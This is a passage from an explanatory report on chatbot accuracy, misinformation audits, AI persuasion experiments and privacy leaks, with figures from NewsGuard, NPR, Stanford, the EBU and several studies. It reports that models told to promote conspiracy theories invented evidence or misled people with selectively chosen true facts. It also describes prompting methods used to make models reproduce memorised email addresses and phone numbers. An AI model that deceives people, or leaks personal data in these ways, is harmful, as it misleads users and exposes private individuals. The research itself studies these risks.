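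The chatbots also debunked the claim more often in 2025. According to a NewsGuard press release (2025), they failed to debunk it, either by repeating it or by not answering, 49% of the time in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The other rows of this table follow from those figures.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
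| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

For every 31 prompts that the chatbots no longer declined, they gave 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer prompts. Under the SimpleQA scoring rule with a one-point penalty per error, the score fell from 33 to 30 per hundred prompts. A reader who believed every answer was therefore slightly worse off. Someone who would have searched the web after getting no answer may have been better off, depending on what the search turned up.

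The near-doubling is less certain than the fall in refusals. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that in July 2025, one month before the second test, chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, hardly more often than a year earlier, and left 5% of prompts unanswered. Together these made an overall failure rate of 25%, down from 40% in June. Chatbots don't change that much in a month, so the swings probably come from the choice of claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate of repeating false claims at just over 28% in January 2026, based on ten claims. A single claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten points to that rate, so the drop from 35% to 28% may not be an improvement.

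Results for individual chatbots are based on even fewer answers. In August 2025, the share of answers containing false claims ranged from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi (Euronews, 2025). Perplexity's share rose from zero to 46% within a year, while Mistral's chatbot stayed at 37%, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). The gap between 10% and 57% is probably too wide to be due to chance, but small differences in the ranking mean little.

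These rates don't describe everyday use, because NewsGuard asks only about stories it knows to be false, but they are more useful for comparing tools. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes such a comparison, which NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. For each story, they wrote a neutral question asking whether the event had happened and a leading question that assumed it had, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Six chatbots, all with web access, debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

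NPR also put the questions to search engines, counting only complete failures. A chatbot failed completely if it never challenged the story, and a search engine did if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries that some search engines show above their links failed more often than the links did. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context. The rarity matters when estimating how often users encounter propaganda, but it doesn't affect the comparison much, because every tool got the same questions.

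(NPR's three-quarters is not a sign of progress over the 65% in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. NPR used no propagandist prompts, and the audit of July 2025 had already found 75%.)

### Accurate answers to misleading questions

*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a study from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tested more directly whether accurate models resist false stories, because it measured accuracy and resistance on the same news. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC reporting. For some questions about the US and Canada, they also wrote a second version with one false detail, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. A robust chatbot would point out the mistake or find the correct facts despite it.

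The four leading models in the comparison scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions. On the altered ones, the best model, Grok 4, scored 70% and the worst, GPT-5, scored 19%, so the gap between best and worst grew from 8 points to 51. Accuracy on normal questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles a question that contains a falsehood, and people who have just read a false story are likely to ask such questions.

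Noticing the false detail didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the altered questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% but answered more of the questions correctly, because its search often found the right facts anyway. A developer who tests only whether a model can spot falsehoods would rank Gemini 3 Pro higher, even though Grok 4 is better for a user who reads only the final answer.

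Most errors on the normal questions came from the search. In 39% of them the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it answered from a different source on a similar topic. When it found a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer. All the models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with around 90% for each of the other five regional services. The models often answered questions about Hindi news from English-language pages. More factual training would not fix this if the search still couldn't find the Hindi article.

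The altered questions probably make the models look worse than they would in ordinary conversation, since the researchers designed the changes to be subtle. The multiple-choice format makes them look better. When chatbots answered in their own words, accuracy on the news questions fell by another 16 to 17 points.

### Journalists' ratings of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied a wider range of faults. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and journalists rated the answers. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). They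 found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of the answers, according to an EBU press release (2025).

The 20% is closer to a rate of misinformation than the 45%. An answer that credits a true statement to the wrong broadcaster has a significant sourcing problem, but it doesn't necessarily give the reader a false belief about the news. Poor sourcing was the main reason 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. A developer could lower the 45% considerably by fixing citations, without making any answer more accurate about events.

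The raters worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants were using, so they knew that reporting well but had a stake in the result. The EBU cited the study in July 2026 when it called for binding rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news. The study found some improvement since an earlier one by the BBC, but the EBU warns that the results for all 22 broadcasters are not directly comparable with the BBC's. The assistants tested in the study are now more than a year old.

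Fact-checkers can help chatbots by publishing corrections, though this doesn't always work. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims in circulation. Models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about the claims. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools make more errors on topics where dubious sources are common and reliable ones scarce. Wack also found that fact-checks may help a great deal once they are in a model's training data. A new correction isn't in the training data yet, so the chatbot has to find it through search and use it instead of the pages that repeat the false story.

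### Falsehoods on request

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on what makes models persuasive. The researchers had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Each model argued for an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

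Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. The more successful training method used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the participant most. With this method, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

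Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims from the conversations. The methods that made the models more persuasive systematically made their claims less accurate. A model that changes someone's view on a tax spreads misinformation only if it uses false claims to do so, because a political opinion is neither true nor false. A developer who trains a model to be persuasive, perhaps to sell something, should therefore expect it to become less accurate and test for that.

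The more persuasive strategies also produced more claims per conversation, so the results don't prove that the false claims caused the persuasion. When told to rely on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other strategies. A model that has to produce so many claims may not have enough true ones. The number of claims could then raise both persuasion and error, even if the false claims persuade nobody. To find out how much the false claims contribute, researchers have to restrict a model to true claims and measure how persuasive it still is.

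### What happens when the model has to tell the truth

Such a test comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults, all on the same plan:

1. The participant names a conspiracy theory that they are unsure about and rates their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people with a rating between 25 and 75 continue.
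2. The participant chats with a model. Chance decides whether the model argues for the theory or against it.
3. The participant rates their belief again.
4. Anyone who heard the case for the theory learns that the model may have used false information. A second conversation corrects its false claims, and the participant gives a final rating.

The researchers varied the model and its instructions between experiments. They also used an AI fact-checker with web access to rate the claims that supported the model's side.

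| Experiment | Model | Instruction on evidence | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | False claims when it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | May invent evidence | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | May invent evidence | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o | Must use only true claims | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent evidence | +23.2 | 40.7% |
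| 4 | Grok 4 | May invent evidence | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | May invent evidence | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| 4 | GPT-5.2 | May invent evidence | −14.0 | 3.6% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Its arguments against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second. Participants in the first experiment rated its arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than those against them. Its standard safeguards made hardly any difference.

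The instruction to tell the truth reduced the effect of promoting a theory from 11.9 points to 4.6, or by 62%. (The reduction is 67% compared with the model without safeguards, but that comparison changes the model as well as the instruction.) Debunking remained about as effective as before, at 11 points.

Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups of participants separately, and those in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. But if the younger participants had been harder to persuade, debunking should have become much weaker too. It didn't, so the instruction is the more likely explanation. The researchers classify all results of the third experiment as exploratory because they hadn't registered it separately in advance.

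It worked partly by making the model argue against the theory. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it made no real attempt to do so. It often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of the effect it had when it was free to invent evidence. By a rough calculation, the failure to promote the theory accounts for 0.148 × (11.9 + 14.4) ≈ 3.9 points of the 7.3-point reduction, and weaker arguments account for the rest.

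### How true claims kept part of the effect

The share of false claims fell by 74%, from 22.8% to 5.9%, but when the model still argued for the theory, its effect fell by only 36%. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering, such as presenting suspicious facts without the context that explains them.

Misleading people with true statements seems to have mattered even when the model was free to lie. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average of 11.9. This comparison isn't randomized, and the accurate conversations may have been about theories with more true facts in their favor. Still, the small difference suggests that invented evidence didn't cause most of the increase in belief.

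If true claims persuade almost as well as false ones, the instruction to be accurate should have weakened the model's arguments less than it did. The model made about 12 relevant checkable claims per conversation in both experiments, so a drop in the number of claims probably doesn't explain the effect. The instruction may also have made the model hedge more or mention evidence against its own side. If so, a filter that deletes only the false sentences would reduce persuasion less than the instruction did.

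Once a model mostly palters, a filter that blocks whole conversations for containing a false claim also barely separates those that mislead people from those that correct them. If 22.8% of claims are false and a conversation contains about 12 claims, a perfect filter would stop roughly 96% of misleading conversations, assuming that errors are independent. Under the truth instruction, with 5.9% of claims false, it would stop about 52%. But it would also stop about 39% of debunking conversations, because 4% of the claims in those were false in the same experiment.

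### Knowledge and willingness

The fourth experiment, which tested leading models of early 2026, shows that a model's knowledge does little to limit what it will write. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 correctly answered 94% and 95% of the normal questions in the Stanford study. But when Costello and colleagues told them to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence, 89% of Gemini's relevant claims and 82% of Grok's were false.

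Models that made more false claims weren't more persuasive either. Of the three models that followed the instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, by 23.2 points. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the GPT-4o experiments, in which falsehoods played a small role.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. The model's developer had evidently built in something that works like the truth instruction, and a user's permission to lie didn't override it. A test for this has to tell the model to mislead people, then record both whether it complies and how many of its claims are false. SimpleQA doesn't give that instruction or measure compliance. In the Stanford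 study, the older GPT-5 did worst of all on questions with a false detail, which is another reason to test the two abilities separately.

Debunking the theory changed what people said they would post much more than promoting it did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would publish a post in favor of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, each increased the proportion who would publish a favorable post by about nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. But nobody posted anything, and private beliefs can also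 do harm, for instance when parents decide against a vaccine.

Correction worked well. After the second conversation, participants in the first two experiments believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the conditions were unusually good, because the correction came immediately, addressed each false claim and followed an admission that the model had probably misled participants, a message that a propagandist's readers do not get.

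### Misleading stories that fact-checkers don't flag

The experiments show that true claims can mislead people, but they don't measure how much damage those claims do in the world. The best evidence on that comes from articles that people wrote and shared. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how 13,206 links about vaccines affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million American Facebook users. The study measured the effects of some stories in experiments with 18,725 people, used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effects of the others, and accounted for how many users had seen each link.

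Per view, a story that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated more than an unflagged story did. But few users saw the flagged stories, while unflagged stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on Facebook. In total, unflagged content that encouraged skepticism about vaccines lowered intentions by an estimated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. At that ratio, removing every flagged story would have prevented about 2% of the combined effect.

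A perfect factuality filter might have done better than 2%, because fact-checkers don't review every false story, so some of the unflagged content may have been false. Facebook also limits the spread of posts that fact-checkers have rated false, which may partly explain the low number of views. These were links on a social network, where one newspaper story can reach millions of people. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and it can add that such deaths are rare or that the cause is still unknown. Checking whether a chatbot's claims are true doesn't measure how reliably it adds this context.

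Defenders of factual limits can reply that false arguments are often the strongest ones, so removing them still helps even if paltering remains. Allen, Watts and Rand's per-view results support this, as does the 62% reduction in Costello and colleagues' third experiment. Some theories also have little true evidence to select from. In the second experiment, one participant's belief in a theory that the government controls behavior with aircraft trails rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. A model limited to true claims would have had much less evidence to offer.

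This reply is convincing for models whose developer enforces the limit, but weaker for models that a propagandist controls, because the propagandist can remove the instruction. Someone could run a model like Hackenburg and colleagues' small one on their own computer. Even for commercial chatbots, the benefit depends on how the limit works. A model that declines to argue for a falsehood, as GPT-5.2 mostly did, prevents more harm than one that argues for it with carefully chosen facts.

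### Measures against selection and framing

A checker could assess an answer's conclusion as well as its individual claims. When Costello and colleagues had an AI fact-checker rate the theories themselves, it rated 91% of them as false, even though most of the claims the models used to support them were accurate. A system that identifies the conclusion an answer promotes and checks it could therefore catch many of the answers in these experiments that mislead readers with accurate claims.

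The checker's task would be harder outside the study. The researchers knew the conclusion because each participant had stated it at the start. A story about a doctor who died after a vaccination may never say that the vaccine is dangerous, and two readers may draw different conclusions from it. The checker would also have to decide which missing facts matter. If it treated too many omissions as important, it would flag ordinary news reports, which always leave something out.

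Evans and colleagues propose letting a listener ask the system whether its last statement was misleading. This avoids part of this problem because the listener names the conclusion. The correction conversations in Costello and colleagues' experiments were somewhat similar, in that a second copy of a model went through what the first had said. They were effective, but the researchers started them, and people who don't suspect anything have no reason to ask.

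The order of information in an answer also matters. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, the answer presented the claim as a report by the French magazine *Le Point*. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI had found no official confirmation. A reader who stopped before then would have seen only the false story. NPR accounted for this by scoring whether the beginning of an answer was accurate, whether the rest properly examined the claim or its source, and whether the conclusion was correct. Developers could use the same three criteria in their own tests with little extra work.

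### Measures against volume, false identity and coordination

A pro-Russian network spread a video that imitated a report by *Le Point*, but the magazine had never published it. A factual check can help here because people can look up whether *Le Point* published the report. A false identity is harder to detect when it belongs to an unknown person. If an account pretends to be a nurse in Leeds and posts only accurate stories about side effects, each story passes the check even though the profile is false. Platforms can respond by verifying identities or removing fake accounts. A developer can train a model to refuse to write in the name of an invented witness, but a request to write as a nurse may also come from a novelist.

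Repeating a false story across many articles can mislead both people and chatbots. Pro-Kremlin sites publish large numbers of articles, and at least one has used AI to publish more, according to NPR. A chatbot that searches the web may then find the same story on many pages that appear to confirm each other. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Developers can counter this before the model writes its answer by ranking or excluding websites based on how much they trust them, and by not counting copies of one article as independent evidence.

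Large amounts of one-sided text can also shape what a model learns in training. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government to questions asked in Chinese than to the same questions in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. A factuality score checks for false claims, so it would miss a favorable tone. Comparing answers to the same question in several languages would reveal it.

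Coordinated posting can be detected only by comparing many messages. If one operator uses a thousand accounts to share a true story about a rare death, each post is accurate, but together they make the danger look common and the worry look widespread. Platforms can look for accounts that post the same material at the same time or share technical traces. A developer whose model writes the posts can look for a customer who requests hundreds of variations on one message and close that customer's account. If the operator runs a downloaded model, the developer cannot see the requests, so only the platforms can detect the campaign.

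## Does a more accurate model leak less private information?

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held a public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim. It added that a court had convicted him of murdering them and trying to kill his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, according to the complaint that the Austrian privacy organization noyb (2025) filed for him with Norway's data protection authority. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to the real one.

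A factuality check with access to the facts of Holmen's life would flag the deaths, the conviction and the sentence, but would pass his home town and the number of his sons. How the developer uses that result then determines what a stranger who asks the same question learns.

| What the developer does | What the stranger reads |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The murder story, Holmen's home town and the number of his sons |
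| Deletes the false claims | His home town and the number of his sons |
| Replaces the false claims with true ones | His home town, the number of his sons and their real ages |
| Blocks the whole answer | Nothing |

Deleting the false claims or replacing them with true ones ends the defamation, but replacing them also reveals more about the children than the original answer did. Blocking the answer protects Holmen completely, but the answer is blocked only because it happened to contain falsehoods.

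The complaint doesn't establish where the true details came from. ChatGPT may have learned them from its training data, or it may have guessed, since Holmen's name is Norwegian and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities.

### False personal data under privacy law

European law treats the false part of the answer as a privacy matter too. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb argues that the murder story is inaccurate personal data about Holmen and so breaks this rule, whether or not anyone else has read it. In this legal sense, a model that makes fewer false statements about people violates privacy less.

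OpenAI's warnings to users that ChatGPT can make mistakes helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit in Georgia, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that a disclaimer can't remove a duty to keep data accurate. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb objects that the false information may still be in the model. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could block data on certain prompts but not correct it.

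noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) until it gives accurate results about Holmen. A model that told every stranger about his home town and his three sons would give accurate results. So would one that declined to discuss him, as long as silence doesn't count as inaccurate, and that would protect him much better.

The complaint is still pending 20 months after filing, according to noyb's case page. The Irish Data Protection Commission now handles it, and the page's last entry is from June 2025.

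Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts this as the only such fine in Europe, and it no longer stands because the Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, before the Italian decision, so Italy should have handed the case over. Other national authorities had already done so, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026).

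The judgment leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. Even if the fine had survived, it would have had little bearing on cases like Holmen's, because the Italian authority had not alleged a breach of the accuracy principle. Its allegations concerned an unreported data breach, the legal basis for training, the privacy policy, age checks and a public information campaign that OpenAI had failed to run. The judgment also weakens noyb's argument that Norway should keep Holmen's case because the Dublin office was a formality. noyb had pointed out that the Italian authority paid no attention to that office.

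### An accuracy test that left out people

Canadian regulators have ruled on accuracy. Federal law there requires personal information to be as accurate as its purpose demands, which is less than perfect accuracy. In May 2026, three of the four offices that investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that OpenAI had failed to meet the accuracy requirements. (The fourth, Quebec's, made no finding on this point.)

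The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tested GPT-4's accuracy in nine areas, including history, math and code, but never on questions about individuals. When the regulators asked for figures on personal information, OpenAI pointed to an outside study that gave ChatGPT a hallucination rate of 3%. That study tested faithfulness, by measuring how often models add false details when they summarize a document. It did not measure how often a model invents a crime when someone types in a name. A developer can therefore report progress on factuality without knowing whether its model has become safer for people like Holmen.

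OpenAI has since added tests in which GPT-5 writes short biographies of notable people, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). This is an improvement, but the tests don't cover people like Holmen, who isn't notable. Min and colleagues' early results showed accuracy dropping steeply as the subjects became more obscure, so good scores on famous people may be a poor guide to accuracy about everyone else. Testing a model's accuracy about private people is also difficult because the tester would first have to collect their personal details.

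### Testing for memorized personal details

Researchers usually measure leakage of true data through memorization, a model's ability to reproduce specific content of its training data. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested Pythia, a family of research models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. Because the training data is public, they could look up what came before each personal detail. The test has four steps:

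1. Find a document in the training data that contains, say, an email address.
2. Give the model up to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the text just before the address.
3. Let the model continue, always choosing the most likely next token.
4. Count a hit if the continuation contains the exact address.

They searched the Pile with automatic detectors, checked 1,750 of the results by hand and kept 483 genuine personal details. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of these details exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

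| Type of detail | Tested | Reproduced by the 160M model | Reproduced by the 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 5 | 42 |
| IP addresses | 127 | 6 | 18 |
| Phone numbers without country code | 61 | 1 | 2 |
| Phone numbers with country code | 81 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 483 | 13 | 66 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from email and IP addresses. The count for phone numbers rose only from 2 to 6 out of 142, which is too few to establish a trend. Subramani and colleagues also report that memorization increases with the amount of training. But the average similarity between the model's output and the real detail stayed about the same over the second half of training, so the evidence that memorization increases with model size is stronger.

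Even a low leak rate can matter, because the Pile contains an estimated 12.6 million email addresses. Many of them may be harmless to leak, such as a company's contact address, and someone who has the 80 tokens before an address may already have the whole document, including the address. A leak is more worrying when the original page has disappeared from the web or was never public.

A factuality check would count each of the 66 reproduced details as correct. Larger models also tend to know more facts, so the better-informed model in a family is likely to leak more private information too. But these results don't show that improving factuality causes leaks. A larger model can store more of everything, including capital cities and phone numbers. If a developer reduces errors by teaching the same model to abstain more often, there is no reason to expect it to memorize more email addresses.

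The Pythia models are also simpler than a commercial chatbot, whose developer may mask personal data before training and teach the model to refuse some requests. The rates show what a model can absorb from unfiltered text but don't predict what a current chatbot will reveal. Subramani and colleagues recommend aggressively filtering and anonymizing the training data.

### Memory or guesswork?

A model can complete an email address it has never seen. If the text before it mentions Ada Verrin, then "ada.verrin@" followed by a popular mail service is a sensible guess. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that much of what earlier studies counted as memorization is guesswork of this kind. They measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt:

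overlap = length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the personal detail / length of the detail

Suppose a page lists the fax number 5550134 followed by the phone number 5550135. The first six of the seven digits match, an overlap of 86%. A model that copies the fax number and changes the last digit has a fair chance of getting the phone number right.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, prompting them with the text that preceded each detail in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap between prompt and email address was 90% for the addresses it got right and 50% for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 85% and 18%. When they counted only prompts with an overlap below 50%, the share reproduced fell to nearly zero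 in every language.

They also asked the models for people's email addresses by name, without the original text, and the models got about 0.06% right. Roughly 80% of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses, mostly in a form like first name and last name. The few phone numbers the models got right were all Russian, and in each case the prompt included the person's email address, which contained the digits. With strong cues, the models could also complete details that were not in their training data, so they could not have memorized those.

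It's unclear whether this overturns the results for Pythia. Luo and colleagues didn't test Pythia, and Subramani and colleagues didn't measure overlap, so nobody knows how many of the 66 hits had the answer in the prompt. The two studies also differ in languages, training data and how they chose examples, any of which could help explain why one found 20% of email addresses and the other 1%. The new study does weaken the argument that an increase with model size by itself proves memorization. Its hit rate for email addresses also rose with size, from 0.23% to 1.08%, even though most hits came with strong cues. Larger models are better at guessing as well as at remembering, so either could produce such an increase.

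Controlling for cues can also hide real memorization. If a model has memorized the full address beginning "ada.verrin@" and the prompt contains her name, the prompt and the address overlap heavily, so the strict test excludes the example. The near-zero rates are good evidence that these models rarely recall details without help, but they don't prove that every hit with a strong cue was a guess. Luo and colleagues also left out data added in later training and attacks that use a model's internal workings.

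A person whose address a model reveals may not care whether the model memorized or guessed it, but the developer has to, because the remedies differ. Deleting the address from the training data prevents memorization but doesn't stop a guess based on naming habits. A rule against giving out private addresses can prevent both kinds of disclosure. A guess that any stranger could have made also reveals less than a recalled phone number that nobody could have worked out.

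### Conversations and stored memories

Users also tell chatbots private things, which a model can leak without having memorized anything in training. Suppose a woman mentions to an assistant that her brother Tom is in rehab, and later asks it to write to Tom's employer about his absence. A draft that mentions rehab would be true and faithful to the conversation, but it would disclose something the employer shouldn't know. An assistant that stores notes between conversations could make the same mistake months later. A more complete memory would help it describe Tom's situation accurately, but would also give it more to reveal.

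The best draft would say only that Tom is on leave, which is less informative, and SimpleQA would give no credit to a similarly vague answer. A test for this kind of leak has to specify who will read the text and what that reader is allowed to know, neither of which a fact-checker needs. It also has to check that the model still uses the information when that is appropriate, for instance when the woman asks how to support her brother, because otherwise a model that never used the information would get a perfect score.

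Private information can also leak when a model is trained on users' conversations. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on some of its users' chats, after separating them from the accounts and removing certain identifiers. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners found that this left in other personal information, such as opinions and characteristics, which can reveal someone's health or sexual orientation. Quebec's regulator noted that such training could in some cases disclose information to other users. Users could opt out, but by October 2023 hardly any Canadians had. OpenAI has since built a tool that masks more kinds of identifiers, and offers temporary chats that it doesn't use for training.

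Some leaks don't involve the model. PPC Land recounts that in March 2023, a software error in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Improving the model's answers could not have prevented this leak.

### Correct guesses about people

A model can also infer private traits, such as a writer's religion or health, from the way the person writes. Weidinger and colleagues list correct inference of such traits as a separate risk because it doesn't require the person's data to be in the training set. Greater accuracy has mixed effects on this risk.

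An employer uses a model to guess from the emails of 1,000 employees which of them have depression. Fifty do. The first version of the model correctly classifies 80% of the employees who have depression and 80% of those who don't. The second correctly classifies 96% of each group.

| | 80% version | 96% version |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with depression whom it identifies | 40 | 48 |
| Employees without depression whom it labels as depressed | 190 | 38 |
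| Share of labels that are correct | 17% | 56% |

The better model wrongly labels 152 fewer people, which benefits them. But it exposes eight more people who do have depression, and more than half of its labels are right. An employer might ignore a label that is wrong five times out of six but would be much more tempted to act on one that is usually right, so the 40 people whom both versions identify are worse off too.

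Measuring a model's accuracy doesn't show whether it should make such a guess. Adding "probably" to the answer makes the claim more honest but does little to protect the employee's privacy. The same ability may do a lot of good in a doctor's tool that detects signs of depression in a patient's messages, so the developer has to decide who may ask for which traits and test whether the model refuses other requests.

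### Does privacy training make a model less accurate?

A privacy measure can also have a side effect on accuracy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested this for differential privacy (DP), one of the remedies that Weidinger and colleagues propose for leaks. During training, it caps the effect of each example on the model's parameters and then adds random noise. Its privacy guarantee compares training on a data set D with training on D′, which differs by one record. For any set Y of possible results,

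P(result from D is in Y) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in Y) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is close to zero, the two models are almost indistinguishable, and nobody can tell from the result whether the record was in the data. At ε = 2, one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 7, at ε = 8 by about 3,000, and at ε = 16 by almost nine million. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker may learn far less. Still, ε = 16 is a loose guarantee, so any loss of accuracy at that level is notable.

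Ramesh and colleagues needed facts that weren't in their model's pretraining data, so they chose GPT-J 6B, whose data ends in 2020, and collected Wikipedia articles from after that date, 124 on AI and 231 on science. They mixed these with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles, fine-tuned the model with and without differential privacy, and had it write an article for each title. Then they computed FActScores, the share of claims in the generated article that the original article supports.

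| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Differential privacy (DP) mostly kept the model from learning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on AI articles by 4.8 points, while fine-tuning with DP at ε = 16 raised it by 0.9. On science articles, the gains were 4.0 and 1.5 points. The model ended up below its starting point only at ε = 8 on AI articles, and Ramesh and colleagues say this small drop could be noise. The models fine-tuned with DP therefore hallucinated more than the model fine-tuned without it, but not clearly more than the original model.

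The difference between training with and without DP is less certain for ε = 16 on AI articles than in the other three comparisons. It is statistically significant if every generated text counts separately (p = 0.009), but not if the comparison uses only the least accurate text on each topic (p = 0.079). Texts on the same topic tend to share errors, so counting them separately can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

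Five computer science students also rated claims from the AI articles of two models, one without DP and one with DP at ε = 16. The researchers chose 15 topics on which both models had scored at least 50% and 15 on which both had scored below 50%.

| | Without DP | With DP, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring topics: true claims | 51% | 43% |
| Higher-scoring topics: claims the article supports | 54% | 32% |
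| Lower-scoring topics: true claims | 18% | 17% |
| Lower-scoring topics: claims the article supports | 19% | 9% |

The ratings confirm the direction of the automatic scores and suggest that those scores understate the loss. On the lower-scoring topics, DP halved the share of supported claims but hardly changed the share of true ones. The sample is small, and the automatic checker's verdicts on whether the article supported a claim often differed from the students'.

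### A model trained with privacy from the start

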